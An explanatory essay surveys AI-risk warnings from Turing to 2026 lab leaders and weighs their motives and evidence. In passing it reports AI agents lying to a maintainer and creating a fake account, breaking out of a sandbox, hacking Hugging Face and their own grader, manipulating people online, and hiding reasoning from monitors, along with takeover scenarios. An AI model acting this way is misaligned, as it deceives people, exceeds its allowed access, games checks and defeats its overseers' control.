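# Why prominent figures warn of catastrophic risk from AI, and how they hedge

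## Who has warned the public about AI, and what did they say?

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, or end humanity, are about as old as the electronic computer. For half a century they came mostly from a handful of mathematicians, novelists and engineers, and few people outside those circles took much notice. Since 2023 they have also come from Nobel laureates, the chief executives of the companies that build the most capable systems, and more than a thousand of those companies' staff. Other specialists, some equally eminent, think the fear is misplaced.

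A few terms recur in these statements. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of very many deaths or the collapse of major institutions, whether or not humanity survives. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models.

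Those who issue warnings fear two main dangers: that people will misuse AI, for example to design a biological weapon or bring down a power grid, and that the AI itself will escape control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a news analysis from September 2026, describes a system that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists being shut down. Recursive self-improvement makes loss of control more dangerous, because the systems could outgrow their makers' understanding before anyone could react. Most of the statements below concern loss of control, though "risk" often covers both dangers.

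### From Turing to Gates

On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk by the mathematician Alan Turing. Most of it defends the idea that a computer could behave like a brain, but near the end Turing discussed why people dislike that idea. A thinking machine, he said, "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" The harm he had in mind was mainly a loss of rank. Even if people could still turn off the power at strategic moments, he said, they would feel "greatly humbled", much as if the pig or the rat had overtaken them. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and he called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

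Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), which he gave on a BBC discussion programme. He said that at some stage we should have to "expect the machines to take control", though this time he named no date. Later writers remember this line, and Muehlhauser (2012) quotes it in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the account Turing lacked of how things would go wrong. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article for the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was modest. Checkers programs could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He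 drew the more general point that a machine may work so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only after it has done it, and meanwhile it pursues the goal they gave it to the letter. He imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack and learns its job from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win under those rules even as the country is destroyed. He therefore advised checking that "the purpose put into the machine" is what people actually want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it". Researchers now describe the alignment problem in much the same way. Wiener was careful about dates, and even on when a machine would play master chess, he reported his friends' guesses and declined to add his own.

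The British statistician I. J. Good contributed the other half of the modern argument, recursive self-improvement, though he favored building such a machine. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". The first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build it within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

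Good made darker remarks before and after that paper. In 1959, as Muehlhauser records, he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". In 1970 he explained why being able to switch the machine off might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, pick older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good thus held both that humanity needed the machine to survive and that the machine might destroy humanity, as some of today's company leaders do.

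Unlike these three, Bill Joy worked in the computer industry, as co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) described his discomfort at the thought that he might be building "tools which will enable the construction of the technology that may replace our species". He feared robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) because all three could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. He also cited other people's estimates of the odds of human extinction, including the philosopher John Leslie's "at least 30 percent", which covers all causes and not only AI.

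Famous people began warning the public about AI in 2014. In October, Elon Musk, who then ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". In December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote on the website Reddit that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and that the worry would come a few decades later. None of the three was an AI researcher, which made it easy for people in the field to dismiss them.

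### The field and the companies join in

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, another of those researchers, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought general-purpose AI was decades away but now thought it was closer. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the technology.

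The Superintelligence Statement of 22 October 2025 went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) lists Hinton, four other Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry among the signers, along with two people then working at OpenAI and Anthropic. The term in the headline, AGI (artificial general intelligence), usually means AI that matches people at most mental work, but the signers asked for a halt to AI well beyond that level.

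Lab employees who warned the public about AI used to do so mostly when they quit. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports that by July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for tests. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who heads the company's alignment science team, publicly backed him and stayed in his job.

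Some researchers remain unconvinced. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award (the main prize in computing) with Hinton and Bengio, argues that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself or to dominate unless someone builds one in. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep-learning team, once compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### Paul Christiano in Toronto

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the most pointed warning so far, saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He opened with this claim, which he considered his most important, at the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives the opening at length. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and once led alignment work at OpenAI. When he joined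 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and in which anyone who tried to stop them would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during one. Even if nobody did, he said, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". A permanent takeover is therefore an existential risk in the sense defined above, whether or not anyone dies.

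Christiano also gave an example, which Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) running on Anthropic's model Claude. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, it lied to him and created a fake second user to argue its side. This is good evidence that a current system will deceive people who obstruct it, but much weaker evidence that a system could soon defeat a government. For that claim, Christiano relies on the speed of recent progress, which he called "extremely alarming" over the previous three to six months.

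Several of Paul Christiano's estimates circulated within days, and they measure different things. According to Wells, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next three years at "something like a coin flip" if developers go as fast as they can. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his takeover estimate for the coming year alone. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a broader estimate of "maybe 20 percent" that within a year misaligned AI stops people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview for Patel's podcast, reports a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists within a year. These estimates are roughly consistent, because a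 system can be able to take over without doing so, and AI can wreck ordinary life without taking over, so the takeover estimate should be the lowest of the three for the coming year.

### How near is the danger?

The time spans in these warnings shorten from Turing's thousand years to Joy's thirty, Hubinger's ten and Christiano's three, but the speakers were dating different events. Turing's thousand years was an outer limit for machines that outthink people, and in the same talk he thought it probable that a machine could pass for a person in a typed examination by the end of the century. Joy was dating the hardware. Only the recent figures date the disaster itself. Good's 1965 forecast also breaks the pattern, since it allowed thirty-five years at most and the machine he predicted had not arrived by the end of the century. Hinton, who has watched the field for longer than almost anyone,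 gives the trend some support: he told the Toronto audience that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed. Still, it is easier to establish that the speakers have changed than that the danger is closer. The change in speakers matters because a serving employee has better information than Hawking had and more at stake in what the public believes.

### Three questions about a warning

People who argue about these statements tend to treat three questions as one: whether a warning is true, whether the speaker means it, and whether it is well worded.

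Whether a warning is true depends on what AI systems can do, what they will be able to do, and how well anyone can control them. The speaker's motives and the size of the audience don't show whether it is true. Good's forecast for the twentieth century was wrong, though he appears to have believed it. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views, while Leike's drew about 6 million for a similar message. As Lichtenberg points out, a belief can spread simply because people keep hearing it, whether it is true or false.

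Wilkins doubts Christiano's sincerity. He asks why researchers like Christiano would not spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls" if they really believed that their company's products could wipe out humanity. That is a fair question for a member of OpenAI's board, even if, by Patel's account, he was speaking as a private citizen in the interview. It isn't decisive, because someone who believed the warning might take a board seat to act on it. And even if Christiano were a complete hypocrite, that would not change the chance of an AI takeover.

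A warning should be judged by what a listener can fairly take from it. A frontier-lab researcher may say "10 per cent" as shorthand for deep uncertainty, as Axios notes, while most people would refuse to board a plane with those odds. Conditions and dates also get lost when warnings are reported. Christiano's coin-flip estimate covered three years and assumed development at full speed. A week later, Wilkins opened his article by applying it to "the next year or so" and did not mention speed until the quotation further down.

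## What reasons do scientists and engineers give for speaking out?

Most of the scientists and engineers who warn about AI have explained why they went public. Their explanations mainly help a listener judge whether they are sincere. A few also help the listener judge whether the warning is true, because they describe something the speaker saw a machine do.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton denied that he left Google in May 2023 to criticise it. *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (DW, 2023) reports that he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) reports further reasons he gave to a journalist. He was 75 and found it harder to remember the fine details that technical work demands. He wanted to tell the public how responsibly Google had behaved,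 and thought such praise would be "much more credible if I'm not there". He also wanted to stop censoring himself, which he thought everyone who works for an organisation does, even when nobody tells them what to say.

Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the computer models that imitated them. Then Google's language model PaLM shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. He came to think that digital intelligence has an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it at once, while people pass on knowledge slowly. His example was an AI doctor that has seen 100 million patients. The knowledge also survives when a computer breaks, since another machine can load a copy.

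Hinton also changed his estimate of the timing. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*. He now spoke of "maybe 20 years, maybe five".

A joke is weak evidence that AI could end humanity, but Hinton's argument for why clever machines would be dangerous doesn't depend on PaLM. He argues that people will let AI systems set their own sub-goals because that makes the systems efficient, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more control. He compares this to a baby who keeps dropping his spoon so that his mother will pick it up. By his own account he had "always kind of ignored" the existential threat, but PaLM changed his sense of how soon the argument might matter. Fortune (2025) reports that in December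 2025 he said he was "probably more worried" than when he left Google, because AI had advanced even faster than he expected.

Journalists have often described Hinton as regretful, but he has fairly consistently rejected most of that description. On 1 May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and quoted him consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He gave Lazarus the same excuse but said, "I don't really have regrets." He said working on AI had been "a wise decision at the time" because the benefits had looked large and certain and the risks distant. In December 2024, the week he collected his Nobel Prize, he told reporters that he felt no guilty regret, meaning regret for something he knew was wrong when he did it. CKPG Today (2024) also quotes him as saying, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier." A year later,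 in an interview that Sun (2025) describes, he said that with the same knowledge he would do the same again.

Hinton has sounded more pessimistic since then. In January 2026 he told the BBC that it made him "very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff", because people weren't taking the dangers seriously. NDTV presented this remark as regret. By November, according to Booth (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, he thought humans might turn out to have been better off never developing AI. This is consistent with what he said in 2023, because he can think his work may end badly without thinking he did wrong. He doesn't give guilt as a reason for speaking out.

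Hinton openly tries to influence governments. Before he travelled to Stockholm, he predicted in University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows* that the Nobel would help when he talked about AI risks: "It will make people take me more seriously." At the Nobel banquet, Hinton (2024), in *Banquet speech*, called for urgent attention from governments and said that companies "motivated by short-term profits" would not put safety first. He has also asked governments to make large companies provide computing power for safety research, according to the University of Toronto. On 16 September 2026 he addressed a briefing for US senators, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A month later he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

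His position on slowing AI development has changed considerably. In 2023 he told Lazarus there was no chance "whatsoever" of a pause, because China wouldn't join one. Kennedy (2026) reports in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* that by November 2026 he wanted to slow development down and doubted Anthropic's argument that it should continue in case China gets there first.

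### Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell's question

A BBC headline on 31 May 2023 reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay published that August, Bengio writes that he never said that. He had said that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built a career on the idea that their work did good. He wrote the essay to explain what he meant, and it is a candid account of changing his mind.

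Bengio's reasons for speaking out start with *Human Compatible*, a book he reviewed in draft in 2019 but didn't act on. Stuart Russell, who wrote it, is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. He wants AI researchers to ask what happens if they succeed in their stated aim of matching and then exceeding human intelligence. They will have built something more capable than themselves, and if its goals differ even slightly from what people intended, it may pursue those goals better than people can correct them. Russell also estimated the value of success at 14 quadrillion dollars, which suggests that people will have a strong incentive to continue.

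Russell's question is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a forecast. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century off can still agree that a field should know what it would do if it succeeded. But the question also doesn't establish when anyone needs to act. Bengio writes that he understood the argument "intellectually" but carried on as before, and he now describes himself as having been "looking the other way". His reasons seemed good at the time. He thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that his lab's systems were too incompetent to feel threatening, and that society would enjoy many benefits first. He also thought future AI would probably work quite differently, so he didn't see how anyone could design safety measures for it yet. Many researchers still argue this way.

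ChatGPT gradually changed that. When it came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. It had largely mastered language, which he hadn't expected. Its successor, GPT-4, reasoned better, even though he suspected that little had changed except the amount of computing power and data. He had also spent two years working on a method that might supply what was still missing. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He accepted Hinton's argument that digital machines would not stop at the human level, and added that speech carries about 39 bits per second, a tiny fraction of what computers exchange. Then he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

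Bengio thinks the evidence was only part of the difficulty. People want to believe that their work is good, he writes, so they brush aside the thought that it may be destructive or reach for a comforting argument. He told *Time* it was like learning that you had been building a bomb. This is a plausible account of his own past, but applying it to other people is risky, since anyone can explain away an opponent's view by attributing it to feelings. Bengio seems aware of this problem, as he says that his own thinking is probably biased too, and he criticises both those who express certainty of doom and those who ridicule the worry as science fiction. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

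Bengio also writes about his family, saying he could neither rationally reject the catastrophic possibilities nor ignore what he felt for his 20-month-old grandson. Hinton described his feelings differently that spring. "Emotionally, I don't believe what I'm saying," he told the New Statesman. "I just believe it intellectually." Bengio describes himself in 2019 in nearly the same way, though he did nothing at the time, whereas Hinton left his job. Evidently a scientist can go public without feeling the danger, although Hinton also told Lazarus that he hadn't slept properly for months.

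### The engineers who resigned

Hinton and Bengio were famous and secure when they spoke out. The engineers who resigned from frontier labs had less standing but a closer view of the companies, and they mostly cite what they saw there.

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much smarter than people, until he left the company in May 2024. He complained that OpenAI had neglected its "safety culture and processes" in favour of its products. OpenAI then dissolved the team, according to Ekkos' *When the Safety Team Leaves*, an unsigned blog post. The post also cites a report from the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler that about half of the staff working on long-term risk had left by the middle of 2024. Adler's count, if right, fits Leike's complaint well, though people also leave companies for better offers.

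Mrinank Sharma worked on safeguards at Anthropic until February 2026, when he posted a letter telling colleagues that "the world is in peril". The letter was about much more than AI, though news reports treated it as another AI warning. Sharma wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises", and Gizmodo complained that he didn't name them and offered only a footnote about a "poly-crisis" and a book of spiritual philosophy. Pring (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI safety researcher says “world is in peril”* that he planned to take a degree in poetry. There is little reason to doubt his sincerity, but the passages the press quoted contain almost no claims about the danger of AI that could turn out true or false.

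Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026, gives much more specific reasons. Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain himself sooner than he had planned. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton cites two incidents, one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another in which Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. He attributes Anthropic's milder record partly to luck. If nothing changes, he expects that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity within a few years.

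The incidents are real, but people can disagree about what they mean. OpenAI said that its system had gone to "extreme lengths" to reach a narrow testing goal. Choe (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* that some researchers think the word "rogue" makes the software sound too human, since people had set the goal. That objection to the word is fair, but it does little to answer Benton. A system that breaks into another company to pass a test is dangerous whether or not it has rebelled, and it is close to what Wiener described in 1960.

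Benton says many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified of the systems they are building. He says they feel "trapped in a race to build superintelligence" because "less conscientious people take their place" if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon similarly complained that Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race to get there first".

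This is Hinton's "normal excuse" again, applied to the future, and it may well be true of each person who uses it. One engineer who leaves probably slows nothing down, and his replacement may care less. But staff at every lab can reason this way, so the race goes on even if most of the people in it would rather stop. Benton therefore doesn't ask his colleagues to resign. He would like companies to hold progress at its current pace, but says they lack legal cover because agreeing to do so could break antitrust law. He also doubts that politicians will act while outsiders can't see what the labs are doing, so he asks for disclosure of progress towards recursive self-improvement, stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, and independent checks on safety.

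He himself chose to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. METR does the kind of outside checking he recommends, so he has a professional interest in the proposal as well as a reason for it.

### Which of these reasons can outsiders check?

The easiest reason to check is that the evidence has changed. Anyone could use ChatGPT and see whether it did what Bengio says it did. Hinton said in the Fortune interview that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and others can repeat the measurement behind that remark. Readers can also check whether the speaker used to think otherwise. Before 2023 Bengio worked on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, and on problems such as discrimination, as one would expect of someone who thought extinction was a remote concern.

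Hinton and Bengio have also publicly tried to influence governments. Hinton briefed senators, and Bengio testified to the US Senate in 2023. These appearances suggest that the two men aren't merely thinking aloud. They show that both want to be heard by people with power, but don't show why.

Freedom from an employer is a harder reason to assess. Hinton spoke out after leaving Google, but nobody else can know what he held back while he worked there. He kept praising the company, so he probably hadn't been holding back complaints about it. The Christian Science Monitor quotes him saying that he wanted to discuss safety "without having to worry about how it interacts with Google's business", a modest and believable concern. Lazarus reports that he once left a job in the United States over government funding of AI, which is some evidence that he acts on principle. By 2026 some researchers no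 longer felt they had to leave before speaking out. Evan Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager, was publicly giving his estimate of the chance of extinction while working for Anthropic. That shows the company tolerates some alarming statements, though his colleagues may still hold others back.

Benton's report of terrified colleagues falls somewhere in between. Hubinger's statement supports it, and so does one by Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher. Lichtenberg notes that Marks echoed Coxon's account. But Benton knew the safety staff best, and people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so his report is weak evidence of how the rest of the company feels.

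Outsiders cannot check whether guilt or love of family led someone to speak out. Bengio has a grandson, but even he may not know whether he would have spoken out without one. Such feelings may explain why a person acts on a belief, but they aren't evidence that the belief is correct, since sceptics have grandchildren too. Reporters have also credited both Hinton and Bengio with more remorse than they expressed, so it is safer to rely on their own words.

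The remaining reason is duty, and Bengio comes closest to stating a duty when he writes that researchers should avoid claims they can't support but "ought to act under uncertainty to take precautions". Scientists disagree about whether knowing more obliges a person to speak, and no observation can settle the question.

### Should scientists be advocates at all?

Climate scientists have argued about public advocacy for longer than AI researchers have. *Advocacy* (2025), a study in the journal *Public Understanding of Science*, is based on interviews with 47 climate scientists about the concerns behind the dispute. Some feared that advocacy compromises a scientist's impartiality and invites accusations of biased science and abuse of authority. Others saw warning the public as their duty, and even as a way to defend the credibility of science. Scientists on both sides were concerned about independence.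 The researchers took no position on whether advocacy is acceptable and suggested that scientists discuss which values may properly enter their public statements. Interviews like these can identify scientists' arguments, but they can't show whether advocacy reduces the public's trust in scientists.

Hinton won his Nobel in physics, for work on neural networks, and openly planned to use it to get a hearing on the future of humanity. A critic could reasonably say he is using his authority in one subject to speak on another. Speaking out can also threaten a scientist's impartiality, since one who has told senators that AI may wipe everyone out will find it embarrassing to change his mind. Bengio worries about this too, and urges researchers not to become "a staunch advocate of a single view".

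The duty to warn is in one way stronger in AI than in climate science, because much of the evidence about frontier AI is held by a few companies. Benton says that one of them could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". If their staff stay silent, the public hears only from the companies. Much of the climate record is public, so people could learn of the danger even if a particular scientist kept quiet. The duty is weaker in another way, because climate scientists who warn about warming can speak for a broad consensus, whereas Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun, their fellow prizewinner. AI researchers who warn the public ought to make clear that they speak for themselves.

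Bengio's answer is to combine two kinds of caution, which he illustrates with the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at perhaps 10 per cent and thought the conservative response was to play the possibility down. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's caution suits deciding what to believe, while Szilard's suits deciding what to do. This useful distinction lets a researcher call for precautions without claiming to be sure. But the example favours Szilard's approach because the chain reaction worked, and people rarely retell stories of scientists who took expensive precautions against something that never happened. Szilard's rule also needs a probability below which people may ignore a possible disaster, and Bengio doesn't give one.

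### Does building neural networks make someone a forecaster?

LeCun made a more personal objection in May 2023 when, according to the New Statesman, he wrote that Hinton's predictions about AI and jobs had been "totally wrong". In the best-known case, Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, but hospitals went on hiring them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's predictions again in October 2026. The general point is that a person can know how a network learns without knowing how hospitals, governments or markets will respond to it.

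Kennedy asks why anyone wouldn't listen to a man who has devoted his life to the science. This is a weak reply to the objection that eminent engineers have no special insight into the future, because his knowledge of the science isn't in dispute. A stronger reply is that the objection applies equally to LeCun, who also made his name with neural networks. His June 2023 claim that "AI will save the world" is as much a forecast about society as anything Hinton has said. If the public should discount engineers who warn about AI for this reason, it should also discount those who reassure.

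The warners' expertise also counts for more on some parts of a warning than on others. Hinton is about as well placed as anyone to answer the technical question of whether copies of a model can pool what they learn. The question of whether anyone knows how to control an AI agent is partly technical. Their expertise counts for less on when such systems will arrive. Hinton and Bengio both went public because their earlier forecasts had been far too slow, which is a reason for some doubt about their new dates. The danger could be closer than they now think or further off. Bengio admits that forecasting AI's effects is more like the reasoning of social scientists than the experiments he is used to.

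At least one social scientist thinks Bengio is worrying about the wrong dangers. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a keynote in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked whether researchers were having "the wrong nightmares" about AI. It also quotes the journalist Alex Reisner, who complained that Bengio talked about AIs that might one day deceive their creators but not about present-day fake videos and mental-health problems. That is a little unfair to Bengio, who worked on discrimination long before he worried about extinction and by 2025 was also speaking publicly about lost jobs, concentrated power and people's attachment to chatbots. Still, Tufekci's training is more relevant than his to how AI will affect public life, and engineers who have just left an AI company are probably better witnesses than either of them to whether such a company will give up its lead for the sake of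 safety.

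## Why do company leaders warn about the technology they sell?

Unlike Hinton and Benton, the heads of frontier labs keep building the technology they warn about. Many people take this as proof that they can't mean what they say. The leaders reply that someone will build very powerful AI whatever they do, that it had better be someone careful, and that only governments can slow everyone down together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written the longest version of this argument, and he has changed his mind about part of it.

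### Why Amodei builds AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way of finding treatments for major diseases. In the earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone who believes this would conclude that delaying AI also leads to deaths, and that a company that simply refused to build it would be responsible for some of them.

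He also argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's founders therefore hoped that a careful company could lower the risk from its competitors' AI as well as its own. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

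Good habits could plausibly spread this way, though the evidence that they do is mostly Amodei's own recollection. He concedes the main difficulty, which is that being in the lead gives a company the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

### What Amodei has asked for

In January 2026 Amodei thought that nobody could slow AI down much. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" without knowing whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. He asked for limited rules at first, with stronger ones if evidence of danger grew, because regulation can backfire and those who doubt the risks might be right. He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because if one company held back, others would build the technology "nearly as fast", and if all the democracies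 held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw room only for "a slight moderation", in which democracies could deny their rivals advanced chips, gain a few years' lead and use some of it to build more carefully.

By June Amodei wanted much more from governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed treating frontier models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws would probably have missed them. He concluded that the dangers had arrived because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic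 model, could find serious security flaws in widely used software.

In the same essay he denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom" when he warned that AI will destroy jobs. He said he gave those warnings so that governments and businesses could prepare. He made a similar point about AI risk in general, calling it his duty as an AI leader to be open about the dangers. He also rejected the view, popular in his industry, that AI merely needs better marketing, and wrote that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real.

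In September, Amodei asked for the slowdown he had called untenable in January, and he gave two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Those agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

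His plan had three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law stands in the way.
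3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive anyone well or act coherently in the world, so using them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to slow down later rather than earlier, but it doesn't explain what changed about China, which in January was his main reason for thinking a slowdown impossible.

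Not much seems to have changed. In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he now wanted laws that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By pacing, he means continuing development but taking enough time over each advance to make it safe. In December, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he said he would support an actual pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. If he doubts that anyone can meet that condition, accepting it commits him to little.

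### Jakub Pachocki and Sam Altman

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, states the dilemma more starkly than Amodei does. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He and a colleague stayed at the office, wondering how to alert others.

Pachocki's reasons for worry are mostly technical. Developers grow an AI system more than they design it, by repeating a simple training step with enormous computing power, and the results sometimes surprise them. OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing the model for that reasoning, so that training gives it no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this safeguard is weakening because newer models can do more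 without writing anything out and are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. This is an admission against OpenAI's interests by its own chief scientist, so the public should probably give it more weight than a general remark about extinction.

Pachocki thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is defence, because people will need powerful AI to secure computer systems, stop rogue agents and invent protection against things like engineered diseases. He adds that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument has some force, since attackers won't wait for defenders to catch up. But a defensive model that its makers can't control would itself be a threat. Pachocki specifies that the defenders must be aligned, and he says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

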